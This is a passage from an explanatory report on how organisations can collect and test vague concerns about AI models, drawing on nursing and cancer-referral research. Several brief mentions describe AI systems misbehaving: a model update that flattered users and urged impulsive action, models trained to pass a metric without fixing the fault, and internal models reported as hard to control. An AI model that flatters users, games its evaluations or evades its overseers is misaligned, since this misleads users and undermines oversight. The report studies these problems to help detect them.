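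An interview usually takes about two hours. Klein and MacGregor prefer incidents from the previous three months, although they found that people remember dramatic ones well even after a year. They also look for incidents in which the expert made a mistake.

The what-if questions are particularly good at revealing expectations. When the researchers asked wildland firefighters what might have happened if they had not acted, the answers showed what the firefighters had expected and why they had acted. These questions may be the most useful part of the interview for investigating a vague concern, because an expert's alarm often begins with a failed expectation.

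Klein and MacGregor found cues especially hard to obtain in interviews when a decision relied on recognition, because the expert was less conscious of them. These are the decisions that most need explaining. Memory can also distort an account, so Klein and colleagues treat the results of such interviews as hypotheses. An interview can produce a list of candidate cues specific enough to check, but it can't establish which one alarmed the expert.

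### What the neonatal nurses knew

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used this method in their 1993 study of neonatal nurses, the source of the story about the two nurses and the baby with sepsis. By asking about specific babies, they drew out signs of infection that the nurses could not at first describe. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

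A questionnaire based on textbooks would have missed the new cues, because nobody would have known to include them. It might also have led researchers to treat some of the nurses' best evidence as reassuring.

According to Kahneman and Klein, Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital before creating the training programme, which has since spread widely through the profession. This confirmation makes it less likely that the cues were unfounded beliefs shared on one ward, but agreement among nurses is weaker evidence than a count of how many babies with each cue went on to develop sepsis.

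In a related study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 14 highly experienced and five less experienced nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of a baby's bowel. The interviewer asked each nurse to describe a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, then one in which her hunch was wrong and one in which she had missed the early signs.

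Nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. The early signs, such as a slightly larger belly, are hard to interpret because nearly every baby in intensive care shows some of them at some point, so the nurses looked for combinations. If they saw one or two early bowel signs, they watched the baby more closely. If signs of infection also appeared, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually told a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant the baby needed immediate attention.

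The interviews turned a general sense of worry into rules that somebody could teach or test. But Militello counted the signs from all the incidents together, so the counts don't show which signs distinguish a correct hunch from a false alarm. She also found few differences between the two groups of nurses, and suggested that two years' experience may be enough to learn these strategies. Alternatively, the experienced nurses may have had additional skills that they couldn't put into words even with help.

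An AI tester has one advantage over a nurse in such an interview, because the whole conversation with the model is usually on record. It is probably still best for the tester to describe what happened before reopening the log, because rereading may create new impressions that are hard to separate from the original one.

Suppose a tester feels that a new model "agrees too readily". The interviewer asks for the first conversation that caused this feeling. In it, the tester described a plan to leave a job and sell candles. The model called the plan bold, but the tester had expected it to ask about savings. The interviewer then asks whether the reply would have seemed odd if the tester had not sounded excited, and the tester thinks it would not have. The team can now test the model by presenting the same plan with and without the excitement.

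### What people look for in informal tests

Many people test AI models informally, and their habits offer another way to make a vague impression more specific. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all AI experts or other technical people. Of these, 82% had "vibe-tested" a model, loosely defined as judging it by trying one's own prompts or tasks, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested.

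The respondents most often tried tasks from their own work and compared models side by side. When judging the replies, 92% considered correctness, 59% considered clarity, and 41% considered whether a reply fitted the way they worked.

The researchers also collected 40 public model comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news articles. They used AI models to extract each case where someone tried a specific task and gave a subjective judgment, checked the results by hand, and grouped the judgments into recurring themes. They ended up with seven input dimensions, which describe what people choose to test, and 11 output dimensions, which describe how they judge the replies. The input dimensions include the difficulty of the task, how much the prompt leaves unsaid and how strictly it limits the reply.

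The list can help a team interpret a tester's complaint. The table pairs typical remarks from the study with their output dimensions. The suggested measurements are illustrations, not part of the study.

| Typical remark | Output dimension | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| "Dumped details" | Cognitive load | New ideas introduced per paragraph |
| "Ignored constraints" | Friction | Share of explicit instructions that the reply follows |
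| "Breaks with tiny changes" | Reliability | Share of reworded prompts that get the same answer |
| "Made bad assumptions" | Ambiguity handling | Share of vague requests that lead to a sensible question |

Itzhak and colleagues then tried to automate this kind of testing. Their system starts with a short description of a user, such as a student with little experience of Python who needs clear explanations. An AI model turns the description into a profile and rewrites standard programming problems as that user might ask them. Two models answer each problem. If only one gives working code, it wins. Otherwise, AI judges decide which reply suits the user better on each dimension, and the system weights their decisions by how much each dimension matters to that user.

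The researchers used 100 problems from each of two collections, four imagined users and four pairs of models. They also gave the models neutral rewordings of the problems that added nothing about the user. The table shows how often GPT‑5.1 beat the smaller GPT‑OSS‑20B on one of the two collections.

| Imagined user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Personalised problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
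| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original problems, GPT‑5.1 tended to give short solutions, while the smaller model wrote more like a tutor. The judges therefore preferred the smaller model for beginners. When the prompts reflected a beginner's needs, the judges usually preferred GPT‑5.1. The neutral rewordings hardly changed the results, so rewording alone does not explain the shift. The shift was much weaker when the judges compared two similar models from the Qwen family.

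Two testers who both judge a model fairly can still disagree about it because they ask it for different things. A team should have them exchange prompts before deciding that one of them is wrong.

The size of the shift is less certain. Both competing models also served as judges in this matchup, and GPT‑5.1 wrote personalised prompts, although the trends were mostly similar when another model wrote them. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the judgments. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original problems, but agreement was low on the personalised ones. The researchers acknowledge that the shifts may partly reflect the judges' own preferences.

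The system also measures how well a reply suits a user, not whether the reply has a fault. The experiments left out the dimensions for safety and for stability across repeated attempts. The beginner's profile gave the highest possible weight to sounding human, so a warm and flattering reply might have scored well.

### Naming a difference and settling on a criterion

A computer can also look for differences that nobody has named. Itzhak and colleagues contrast their work with VibeCheck, a 2024 method by Lisa Dunlap and colleagues that measures such differences for users in general, not for individuals. VibeCheck prompts an AI model to suggest ways in which paired replies from two models differ, such as friendliness. AI judges then score other replies on each suggestion. A difference is useful if the judges' scores agree and if it helps tell the two models apart and predict which reply people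 prefer.

When Dunlap's team compared Llama 3 with GPT‑4, the method described Llama as friendly, funny and somewhat controversial. These traits identified which model had written a reply 80% of the time, but predicted people's preferences only 61% of the time (guessing would give 50%). So the method is better at telling two models apart than at predicting which one people will like, let alone finding which one has a fault.

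Even when people know what they want to measure, their standards may change as they read. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade the outputs of language models. The participants needed criteria to grade, but they also learned what their criteria should be by grading. They added criteria when they saw unexpected mistakes, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

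A team that writes its scoring rules before reading any replies may leave out the fault that matters. But if it keeps changing the rules during a test, they can end up confirming what it already believed. A sensible compromise is to develop the rules on one set of replies, then apply them unchanged to a new set.

### From strange words to an automatic detector

Glitch tokens show how an oddity can lead first to an explanation and then to a general test. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were studying how GPT models represent these tokens as lists of numbers. They kept finding strange tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", grouped near the centre of the set.

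They then asked models to repeat these strings, which should have been trivial. Some replies were evasive or insulting, and others contained an unrelated word. ChatGPT, for example, read "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

Several of the strings were usernames from a Reddit forum where members count upwards together, one number per post. The likely cause was that these names were common in the text developers used to build the list of tokens, but rare or absent in the text they used to train the models. The models therefore had an entry for each name but had learned almost nothing about it.

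If this explanation was right, other poorly trained tokens should cause similar trouble, even if nobody had yet seen an odd reply to them. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo published a way to find these tokens automatically. Their method looks for tokens whose numbers resemble those of tokens known to be unused in training, then checks the most suspicious ones by asking the model to repeat them. Land and Bartolo found poorly trained tokens in many models.

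This case was unusually easy because the failure was unambiguous (the model either repeats a word or doesn't) and its cause left a trace inside the model that a program could search for. A concern that a model is too agreeable has neither advantage, so a team has to design a comparison that could reveal the fault in the model's replies.

### A worked example: "it agrees too readily"

Suppose the team from the earlier interview wants to test whether its new model agrees too readily with users. It should first list other explanations for the tester's impression and work out what results to expect if each were true.

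| Possible explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The new model gives up correct answers to agree with users | It accepts more false claims when the user believes them, and this effect is larger than in the previous model |
| The new model accepts almost any claim | It accepts many false claims whatever the user thinks |
| The new model is only warmer | It sounds friendlier but accepts no more false claims |
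| The previous model had the same habit | The user's opinion affects both models equally |
| The tester happened to see a few unusual replies | The effect disappears with repeated runs and new claims |

Next, the team collects 200 false claims that it did not discuss in the interview. One is that a company losing £2 on every mug can solve the problem by selling ten times as many at the same price and cost. The model is asked whether each claim is right in three versions of a prompt. In the first, the user adds, "I'm fairly sure this is right," and in the second, "I'm fairly sure this is wrong." These two versions differ by a single word, so any consistent difference between the replies must come from the user's stated opinion. In the third, the user adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead of an opinion, which serves the same purpose as the neutral rewordings in the study by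 Itzhak and colleagues.

The team also needs true claims. Otherwise, a model that contradicted everybody would seem to have no problem.

Both models answer every prompt ten times. People or an AI judge then decide whether each reply accepts the claim, without knowing which model wrote it. Here are some invented results for the false claims:

| | No opinion | User thinks the claim is right | User thinks the claim is wrong | Effect of the user's opinion |
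|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 6% | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| New model | 7% | 21% | 5% | 16 points |

The models perform almost equally well when the user gives no opinion, so the new one has not simply become worse at recognising false claims. But the user's opinion now has a much larger effect:

(21 − 5) − (9 − 5) = 12 points

The team still has to ask whether chance could explain this. Each percentage comes from 2,000 replies, but ten replies to the same prompt tend to be alike, so they provide much less evidence than ten replies to different prompts. It is safer to calculate the increase separately for each claim and treat the 200 results as the data. If these have a standard deviation of 40 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average is:

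12 ± 1.96 × 40/√200 ≈ 12 ± 5.5

The interval runs from about 6 to 18 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The team should decide before the test what result would count against the concern. It might choose 5 points as the smallest increase that would matter. An interval from −2 to 4 would then be good evidence against the concern in this form, because its upper end is below 5. An interval from −3 to 9 would be inconclusive, and the team would need to test more claims. Without such a rule, people who believe the tester could treat a small increase as confirmation, and people who want to launch the model could dismiss a large one.

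A user's opinion is sometimes real evidence, for instance when a doctor describes a patient, and the model may then be right to take it into account. The test should therefore use claims where the user's confidence adds no relevant information. The claims also have to be difficult enough. If both models reject all of them whatever the user thinks, the team will learn little about how the models behave when the answer is less obvious.

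### Why a test needs repeats and variants

Using 200 claims and ten attempts at each prompt is worthwhile because a few attempts can be misleading, as a recent test of simple tasks shows. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media after new models came out. They sorted these into types and found that a single prompt often mixed several skills, which made it hard to tell what had gone wrong. They therefore wrote new prompts that each tested one skill, such as counting objects in a picture.

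The researchers then created close variants of each original prompt, changing the names, order or layout but keeping the same underlying task. The finished test has 136 families of four prompts, or 544 in all. The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT‑6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on whole families.

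Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, because any one of the 16 answers can spoil the result. GPT‑6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single attempts. If its mistakes were spread evenly and at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right with this probability:

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70%

The model actually reached 92.4%, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few prompts. It also answered the same prompt correctly four times in a row 97.5% of the time, almost the same as its score on single attempts, so it must have failed some prompts nearly every time and passed the rest nearly every time. Since repeating a prompt would reveal little about this model, testers could learn much more by changing the wording.

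The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash‑Lite, was much less consistent. It was right on 68.7% of single attempts, but it answered only 52.6% of prompts correctly four times in a row. Averaged across all the models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it sometimes failed. A tester needs variants to find the prompts a model always fails and repeats to find those it sometimes fails.

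In one family of spatial puzzles, the results depended heavily on the tester's choice of wording. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three prompts drew only 11 wrong answers in total. A tester who tried only one of those three would probably have seen no problem, and one who tried only the difficult variant might have concluded that most models could not do this kind of puzzle at all.

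These results are weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the figures don't apply to flattery. But the same problem could easily arise in a test of agreement. A model might resist a user who is "fairly sure" and give in to one who is "worried that everyone else is wrong". The team should therefore use many claims and also word the user's opinion in several ways.

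### What one measure leaves out

The worked example measures whether a model accepts false claims, but the tester's original worry may have been much broader. A model can reject every false claim and still praise a reckless plan, encourage a user's anger or keep a conversation going for too long. The GPT‑4o update of April 2025 fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. A test of factual agreement could have missed that behaviour.

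Even a good measure can stop being useful once developers train a model to do well on it. The model may learn to reject claims that come with the phrase "I'm fairly sure" but remain just as easy to sway in other ways. It may also become needlessly argumentative. In either case the score improves, and colleagues may wrongly tell the tester that the problem is gone.

The simplest precaution is to keep the tester's original words and conversations alongside the score, so people can see which parts of the concern the test covers. The tester should also read the prompts before the test begins and say whether a bad result would explain their unease.

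Afterwards, the team can check whether the measure missed anything. The team could show the tester 40 pairs of replies, one from each model, in which both replies reject the false claim. The tester tries to pick the new model's reply in each pair without seeing labels. Someone guessing would get about 20 right, and would get 28 or more right less than 1% of the time. If the tester does that well, the models still differ in some way that the measure doesn't capture. The difference may only be in style, but the pairs the tester got right would be useful in another interview.

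## How organisations collect concerns

A team can test only the concerns that reach it. Testers may keep quiet because they have no evidence to show their colleagues, and users may not know where to send a complaint. Hospitals have worked on this problem for longer than AI companies. Some accept a doctor's gut feeling as a reason to investigate a patient, some infer nurses' worry from their notes, and English hospitals let families ask for a second opinion. AI developers and outside researchers have also set up ways to report failures, but most of these suit people who can already say what is wrong.

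### Letting a feeling count as a reason

Urgent referral routes for suspected cancer usually require a symptom that points to a particular cancer, such as rectal bleeding. About half of cancer patients have no such symptom before their diagnosis, so in 2011 Denmark introduced a route for people with serious but non-specific symptoms. The accepted reasons for referral include weight loss, fatigue, unexplained fever and the GP's gut feeling that the patient has cancer. The GP first has to examine the patient and order a set of blood tests. The hospital then bases any diagnosis on tests, which usually include a scan of the chest, abdomen and pelvis.

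*Risk of cancer and serious disease in Danish patients with urgent referral* (Grønnemose, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 6,698 referrals to one diagnostic centre in the province of Funen from 2014 to 2021. Of these, 20.2% led to a diagnosis of cancer and a further 24.4% to a diagnosis of another serious disease. The paper does not report how many of the referrals involved a gut feeling.

An earlier study from another part of Denmark gives a rough idea of its contribution. Ingeman, Christensen and colleagues (2015), in *The Danish cancer pathway for patients with serious non-specific symptoms and signs*, collected questionnaires from GPs about 1,278 referrals. The GPs noted a gut feeling about 287 of the patients, and 69 of those (24.0%) had cancer, compared with 138 of the other 991 (13.9%). The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, which is low partly because the GPs were already worried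 about everyone they referred.

Those 69 patients made up a third of the 207 who had cancer. Gut feeling could therefore account for at most a third of the cancers, and only if the GPs would not have referred any of the 69 without it. But 60 of them also had weight loss, fatigue, a poor general condition or an abnormal blood test, which might have been reason enough to refer them. In that case, no more than nine patients, or about 4% of the 207, would have gone unreferred without gut feeling. If the same shares applied in Funen, gut feeling would account for between about 60 and 450 of the 1,352 cancers, a range too wide to support any strong claim.

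English results are similar. Chapman, Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *First results from five multidisciplinary diagnostic centre (MDC) projects*, studied 2,961 referrals, 8% of which led to a cancer diagnosis. The rate was 11.2% when the GP had noted "clinical suspicion" and 6.2% otherwise. Suspicion was the only reason listed for referral for 124 patients. Even if 11.2% of them had cancer, that would be only about 14 of the 240 cancer patients.

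The Funen figures also show that the share of referrals that find cancer can fall as a channel becomes popular. Between 2014 and 2016, while the centre served the same area, yearly referrals rose from 299 to 688 and the number of cancers from 118 to 157. The 389 extra referrals came with 39 extra cancers, or 10%, compared with 39.5% in 2014. A manager who looked only at the share would think the route was failing, although it was finding more cancers.

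Before GPs could refer patients with non-specific cancer symptoms to rapid diagnostic centres, some bent the rules. White, Robinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 English GPs for *GP referral to rapid diagnostic centres for non-specific cancer symptoms*. The GPs said the new centre reduced the need to "game the system", and one recalled having "really fudged the numbers" so that an earlier patient met the criteria for another route. This may have helped the patient, but it also left a misleading record of why the doctor was worried. If AI testers have to give a measurable reason for every concern, some may also give one that has little to do with what they noticed.

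The centre's form has a space for the GP to explain the concern in ordinary words. Some GPs felt that this gave their judgment legitimacy, although one found it a burden. Some also worried about sending too many patients, and one thought the centre could become an easy way to pass on responsibility.

Without a formal route, a concern depends on the goodwill of whoever receives it. In their 2020 review, Friedemann Smith and colleagues describe cases in which GPs referred patients on a gut feeling, specialists rejected the referrals for lack of clinical evidence, and the patients turned out to have cancer. GPs are more likely to remember these cases than rejections that proved right. The review also mentions a proposal to use risk calculators to "legitimise" such referrals, but this would work only if the feeling came from known symptoms or risk factors.

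*Diagnostic centres for non-specific symptoms of possible cancer* (Thye-Rønn, Laursen and colleagues, 2026) reports that English centres had assessed more than 65,000 patients by 2024, and that between 3% and 15% had cancer, depending on the centre. Researchers don't yet know whether the centres find cancer at an earlier stage or help people live longer. The scans also find unrelated abnormalities about as often as cancer, which leads to more tests. Researchers know little about the patients whom GPs chose not to refer.

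One lesson for AI is to investigate concerns broadly. According to the University of Oxford, 8.8% of the patients referred to Oxfordshire's centre between 2017 and 2023 had cancer, but 10.9% had another serious disease. A doctor can be right that a patient is seriously ill but mistaken about the disease. An AI tester can make the same kind of mistake, so a team that checks only the tester's first guess may dismiss a justified concern.

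### Inferring worry from nurses' notes

Nurses who are worried about a patient often check on them more frequently and write extra comments. In a paper record, a nurse could circle a number in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. Electronic records have no good equivalent, and colleagues rarely read the comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*.

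The CONCERN early warning system treats nurses' record-keeping habits as signs of worry. Its developers trained a machine-learning model on 217,166 hospital stays to predict from these habits whether a patient would get worse within 24 hours. The system marks each patient green, yellow or red, updates the mark every hour and shows it to the whole care team. Nurses do not have to file a report or even decide that they are worried.

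*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested it for a year at each of two American health systems. The trial randomly assigned 37 hospital units to see the marks and 37 to carry on as usual, and analysed 60,893 stays. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system (confidence interval 22% to 47%). The average stay was 6.6 days with it and 7.2 without.

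Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which the researchers see as a sign that staff acted earlier. But the analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so it did not count deaths that came after an unplanned transfer. More transfers could therefore reduce the number of deaths counted and make the system look better than it was. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because there were only about 1.8 extra transfers per 1,000 stays, compared with 4 fewer deaths.

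The trial is strong evidence that a hospital can use worry that nobody has formally reported, but weaker evidence that nurses' hunches are accurate, because the model also used information such as the time of day and the length of the stay. But Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without the nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

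An AI company could look for similar traces. A tester who repeats a prompt eight times or saves an odd reply may be uneasy without having said so. The red-teamers who said goodbye to ChatGPT's new voice also revealed something that a written report might have left out. But CONCERN's developers could learn from hundreds of thousands of hospital stays with known outcomes, and AI companies have no comparable record of which testers' worries proved right. Testers may also change their behaviour if they know software is scoring it. Hospital staff could do the same if managers began to reward or discourage extra notes.

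### A right to call for a second look

Martha's Rule is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after doctors at a London hospital failed to act on her parents' concerns. It gives patients, families and staff a number to call at any hour for an urgent review by a different clinical team. Callers don't need a diagnosis or the agreement of the doctor in charge.

NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls from September 2024 to March 2026, 72% of them through the route for families and carers. NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that a third (4,047) of the 12,301 calls made by February helped identify a patient whose condition was getting worse. As a result, 2,310 patients had their treatment changed, including 524 who moved to a higher level of care.

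Staff were right more often than other callers. Newswav's *The 'life-saving' impact Martha's Rule is having in NHS hospitals* reports that 1,080 of the 1,781 staff calls (61%) helped identify a deteriorating patient. That leaves 2,967 helpful calls among the other 10,520, or 28%. A hospital that accepted calls only from staff would have far fewer false alarms, but it would lose nearly three-quarters of the calls that helped. An AI company that listens only to its experts may similarly avoid false alarms but miss valid concerns.

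Open access has produced a manageable number of calls. The two totals imply about 1,200 calls in March 2026, or between five and six per participating hospital site. A chatbot with millions of users would receive far more reports, but a company might have only a few dozen testers and could investigate every concern they raise.

These figures don't show how many of the patients would have deteriorated unnoticed without a call. Ward staff might have noticed some of the cases an hour later, and the totals leave out patients who got worse when nobody called. Further evaluation is planned, but the government is already expanding the scheme. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) announced the maternity extension in June, and Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that all emergency departments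 will have the scheme by March 2028.

### How the wording changes the answer

The question an organisation asks can matter as much as whom it asks. *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children* (Pöyry, Turunen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the parents of 2,375 children at a Finnish emergency department before a doctor saw the child. Of these children, 567 (23.9%) turned out to have a severe illness. The table compares two of the questions, with likelihood ratios calculated from the study's figures.

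| | How worried are you? (moderately or very) | Is your child particularly ill, or is something seriously wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who answered | 99.3% | 78.4% |
| Sensitivity | 91.0% | 49.4% |
| Specificity | 17.5% | 72.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Likelihood ratio of no alarm | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Parents seldom take a child to an emergency department unless they are worried, so most parents of children with mild illnesses were worried too, and doctors could learn almost nothing from worry alone. Asking whether parents thought something was seriously wrong was more informative when they said yes, but this question missed half of the severe illnesses, and about a fifth of parents did not answer it. It was more reassuring when parents said they were not worried than when they said they did not think anything was seriously wrong.

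Neither question is accurate enough to rely on, and the sample was incomplete because at busy times staff did not offer most families the questionnaire. But the comparison suggests that asking testers "Do you have any concerns?" and "Do you think something is seriously wrong?" will produce very different numbers of alarms. A company could ask both and allow "I can't tell" as an answer. It should keep the wording the same from one model to the next, or it won't know whether a rise in concern comes from the new model or the new wording.

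### Reporting AI failures from outside

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), Cabrera and colleagues studied how developers could use ordinary users' descriptions of how or why a model had failed. Their tool, Deblinder, helped developers group similar reports, form a hypothesis about the common cause and gather more examples to check it. The researchers tried it with ten AI practitioners and also showed that collecting more data on the problem areas could improve a model.

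This work predates ChatGPT and dealt with narrower systems, but its order of steps still makes sense. Users first describe the failure in their own words, and developers create categories afterwards. If a form starts with a menu of known problems, users may put an unfamiliar one in the wrong category.

More recent proposals borrow from software security, where researchers routinely report flaws to the companies responsible. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for a standard report form and agreed rules of conduct for people who look for flaws in AI systems. It also calls on developers to accept reports of many kinds of flaw and to protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Because a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models, it proposes shared infrastructure for passing reports on.

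These measures would mostly help people who can demonstrate a flaw. A user whose chatbot has become steadily more admiring over six months may have nothing that a stranger can reproduce, and a psychiatrist with a gut feeling about delusions, as Østergaard had in 2023, has even less to show. A reporting programme could accept their reports in a separate category for unconfirmed concerns, which staff would not judge by whether they could reproduce the problem immediately.

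The AI Incident Database, a public database that began in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, largely from news reports. Developers can use it to check whether a seemingly new failure has happened before. But cases are usually added only after somebody has publicised them, so the database is unlikely to include a tester's unease about an unreleased model.

### What staff can report, and to whom

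Staff see models before anyone else, but they often raise concerns informally. OpenAI's Model Behavior team reportedly discussed the sycophancy of the April 2025 update in a Slack channel. A chat channel makes it easy to mention a half-formed worry, but the worry can be overlooked as new messages arrive unless somebody has a duty to read it and reply.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with company boards, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

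California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, meets some of these demands. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a tester who thinks a model has become too flattering would probably have to rely on the company's ordinary channels.

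Some insider judgments reach the public only through journalists. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios (November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Axios also reported that the models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, so the employees' worries did not rest on intuition alone.

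The doubts attributed to "many employees" deserve serious attention because these employees know the models far better than outsiders do. But "many employees" could mean a handful of teams or half the company, and readers can't tell which employees had used the models themselves and which had heard about them from colleagues. If the companies had asked all their testers the same question and kept dated answers, they would have much better evidence of how widespread the doubts were and what caused them.

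The table compares the main routes. The entries on staff chat describe a typical informal channel, not any particular company's.

| Route | Who can report | What it records | What a report triggers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer referral | Mostly GPs | Symptoms, test results and the GP's concern | A scan, usually within days | Patients whom GPs don't refer; unrelated findings |
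| CONCERN | Nurses, without filing a report | Patterns in their notes | A coloured mark that the care team can see | Needs many past cases with known outcomes |
| Martha's Rule | Patients, families and staff | A call about one patient | An urgent review by another team | People who don't know about it or don't dare to call |
| Proposed flaw disclosure | Outside researchers and users | A flaw, ideally with steps to reproduce it | An investigation and warnings to other developers | Vague or gradual problems |
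| AI Incident Database | Anyone | A harm or near miss | A public entry | Usually comes after the event |
| Staff chat | Staff with access | Informal remarks | Nothing, unless somebody takes it up | Nobody is responsible for replying |

### What a useful record contains

A concern record should be quick to write, or people will put it off until they have more evidence. It should also include enough detail for a colleague to investigate. This invented example uses the tester from the previous section who asked a model about selling candles.

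| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| System and time | Test version B, memory on, Tuesday at 10:40 |
| The conversation, unedited | Full log attached |
| The person's first description | "It's a bit too keen" |
| What the person expected | "I thought it would ask about my savings" |
| Basis for comparison | Used the previous version daily for four months |
| Strength of the concern | Worried: yes. Something seriously wrong: can't tell |
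| What the person had already heard | Nothing from other testers |
| Who will reply, and when | A named colleague, by Friday |

The tester needs to write only the description and the expectation. Software can add the version, time and log, and the colleague who takes up the concern can ask about the rest. The form should not require an explanation, and if the tester offers one, the record should label it as a guess.

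Recording the date of each concern is useful even if nobody acts on the concern. Dates can settle disputes like the one over what OpenAI's testers had noticed before the April 2025 launch, and they let a company compare past concerns with later outcomes.

Users' conversations need more care because they may contain private information. A feedback button can ask for permission to attach the conversation.

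### Duplicates and the work of sorting

When many people report the same problem, merging the reports saves work. The AI Incident Database, for example, files several reports of one event under a single incident. The organisation should still keep every original report and record its date. Two testers who notice a problem independently provide much stronger evidence than one, but twenty people who have read the same viral post may add very little.

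Reports that sound alike can describe different faults. Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude in August 2025 to three separate bugs. If staff had merged the complaints into one entry and closed it after fixing the first bug, they could have missed the other two. It is safer to treat each grouping as a guess that the reports share a cause, and to split it if the details don't match.

Organisations can quickly receive more reports than their staff can read. A company that receives 20,000 reports a week and spends three minutes on each needs 25 people reading full time. AI models can do much of the sorting. But if they sort reports into known categories, reports of unknown failures will tend to be left uncategorised, and busy staff are most likely to skip those.

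Reading a random sample of these leftovers would help. Suppose there are 5,000 of them and 1% describe the same new fault. A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of these reports and an 80% chance of including at least two, which may be enough for an attentive reader to suspect a pattern. The sample would probably miss a much rarer fault, so staff should also read reports of serious harm first, however few there are.

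### Fear of looking foolish, and silence afterwards

People may hold back concerns even when a channel exists. In *GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk*, doctors said they treated gut feelings as prompts to gather more evidence, partly to avoid criticism for being "unscientific". Gathering evidence is sensible, but if a tester says nothing until the evidence is complete, an AI model might be released before they raise the concern.

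Differences in rank make this worse. Martha's parents told Newswav that trained staff using the helpline was clear evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to challenge still affect care. The call figures alone can't prove this, because staff may also call to get help faster. But a way to bypass the person in charge is clearly useful to someone who expects that person to dismiss their concern.

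Companies can make speaking up less awkward by asking every tester, including those with no concerns, for a short written judgment before each launch. Then nobody has to volunteer as the lone objector. Testers should write their answers before they discuss the model, so that a confident colleague does not influence the rest. Managers also need to accept that many concerns will not reveal a problem. Two-thirds of Martha's Rule calls did not help identify a deteriorating patient. A company that treated concerns of this kind as mistakes would soon receive fewer useful ones.

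How an organisation responds to a report affects whether people make another. Some users who complained about Claude Code in early 2026 felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Some of the GPs White and colleagues interviewed knew little about what happened to patients at the diagnostic centre and had not learned the outcome of every referral. Thye-Rønn and colleagues recommend giving doctors feedback on their referrals. Without feedback, people can't learn which of their feelings were justified, and may conclude that nobody is reading their reports.

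A reply to a tester can be brief, but it should be specific. "We couldn't reproduce this" is less useful than "We tried your prompt 20 times without memory and saw nothing unusual." The second reply lets the tester point out that the strange output appeared only with memory switched on.

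## Checking concerns and deciding whether to act

An organisation that keeps dated records of concerns can eventually learn whose concerns tend to be right, but this takes many cases. Managers often have to decide about a release before they know whether the latest concern is justified, so they need a method for making that decision as well as one for measuring people's accuracy over time.

### Scoring concerns

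A concern counts as evidence of skill only if the person gave it a probability before anyone knew the outcome. A tester might write "20% chance that colleagues will find a fault worth fixing by 1 March". Before anyone starts looking, the team should agree on the deadline and on what counts as worth fixing.

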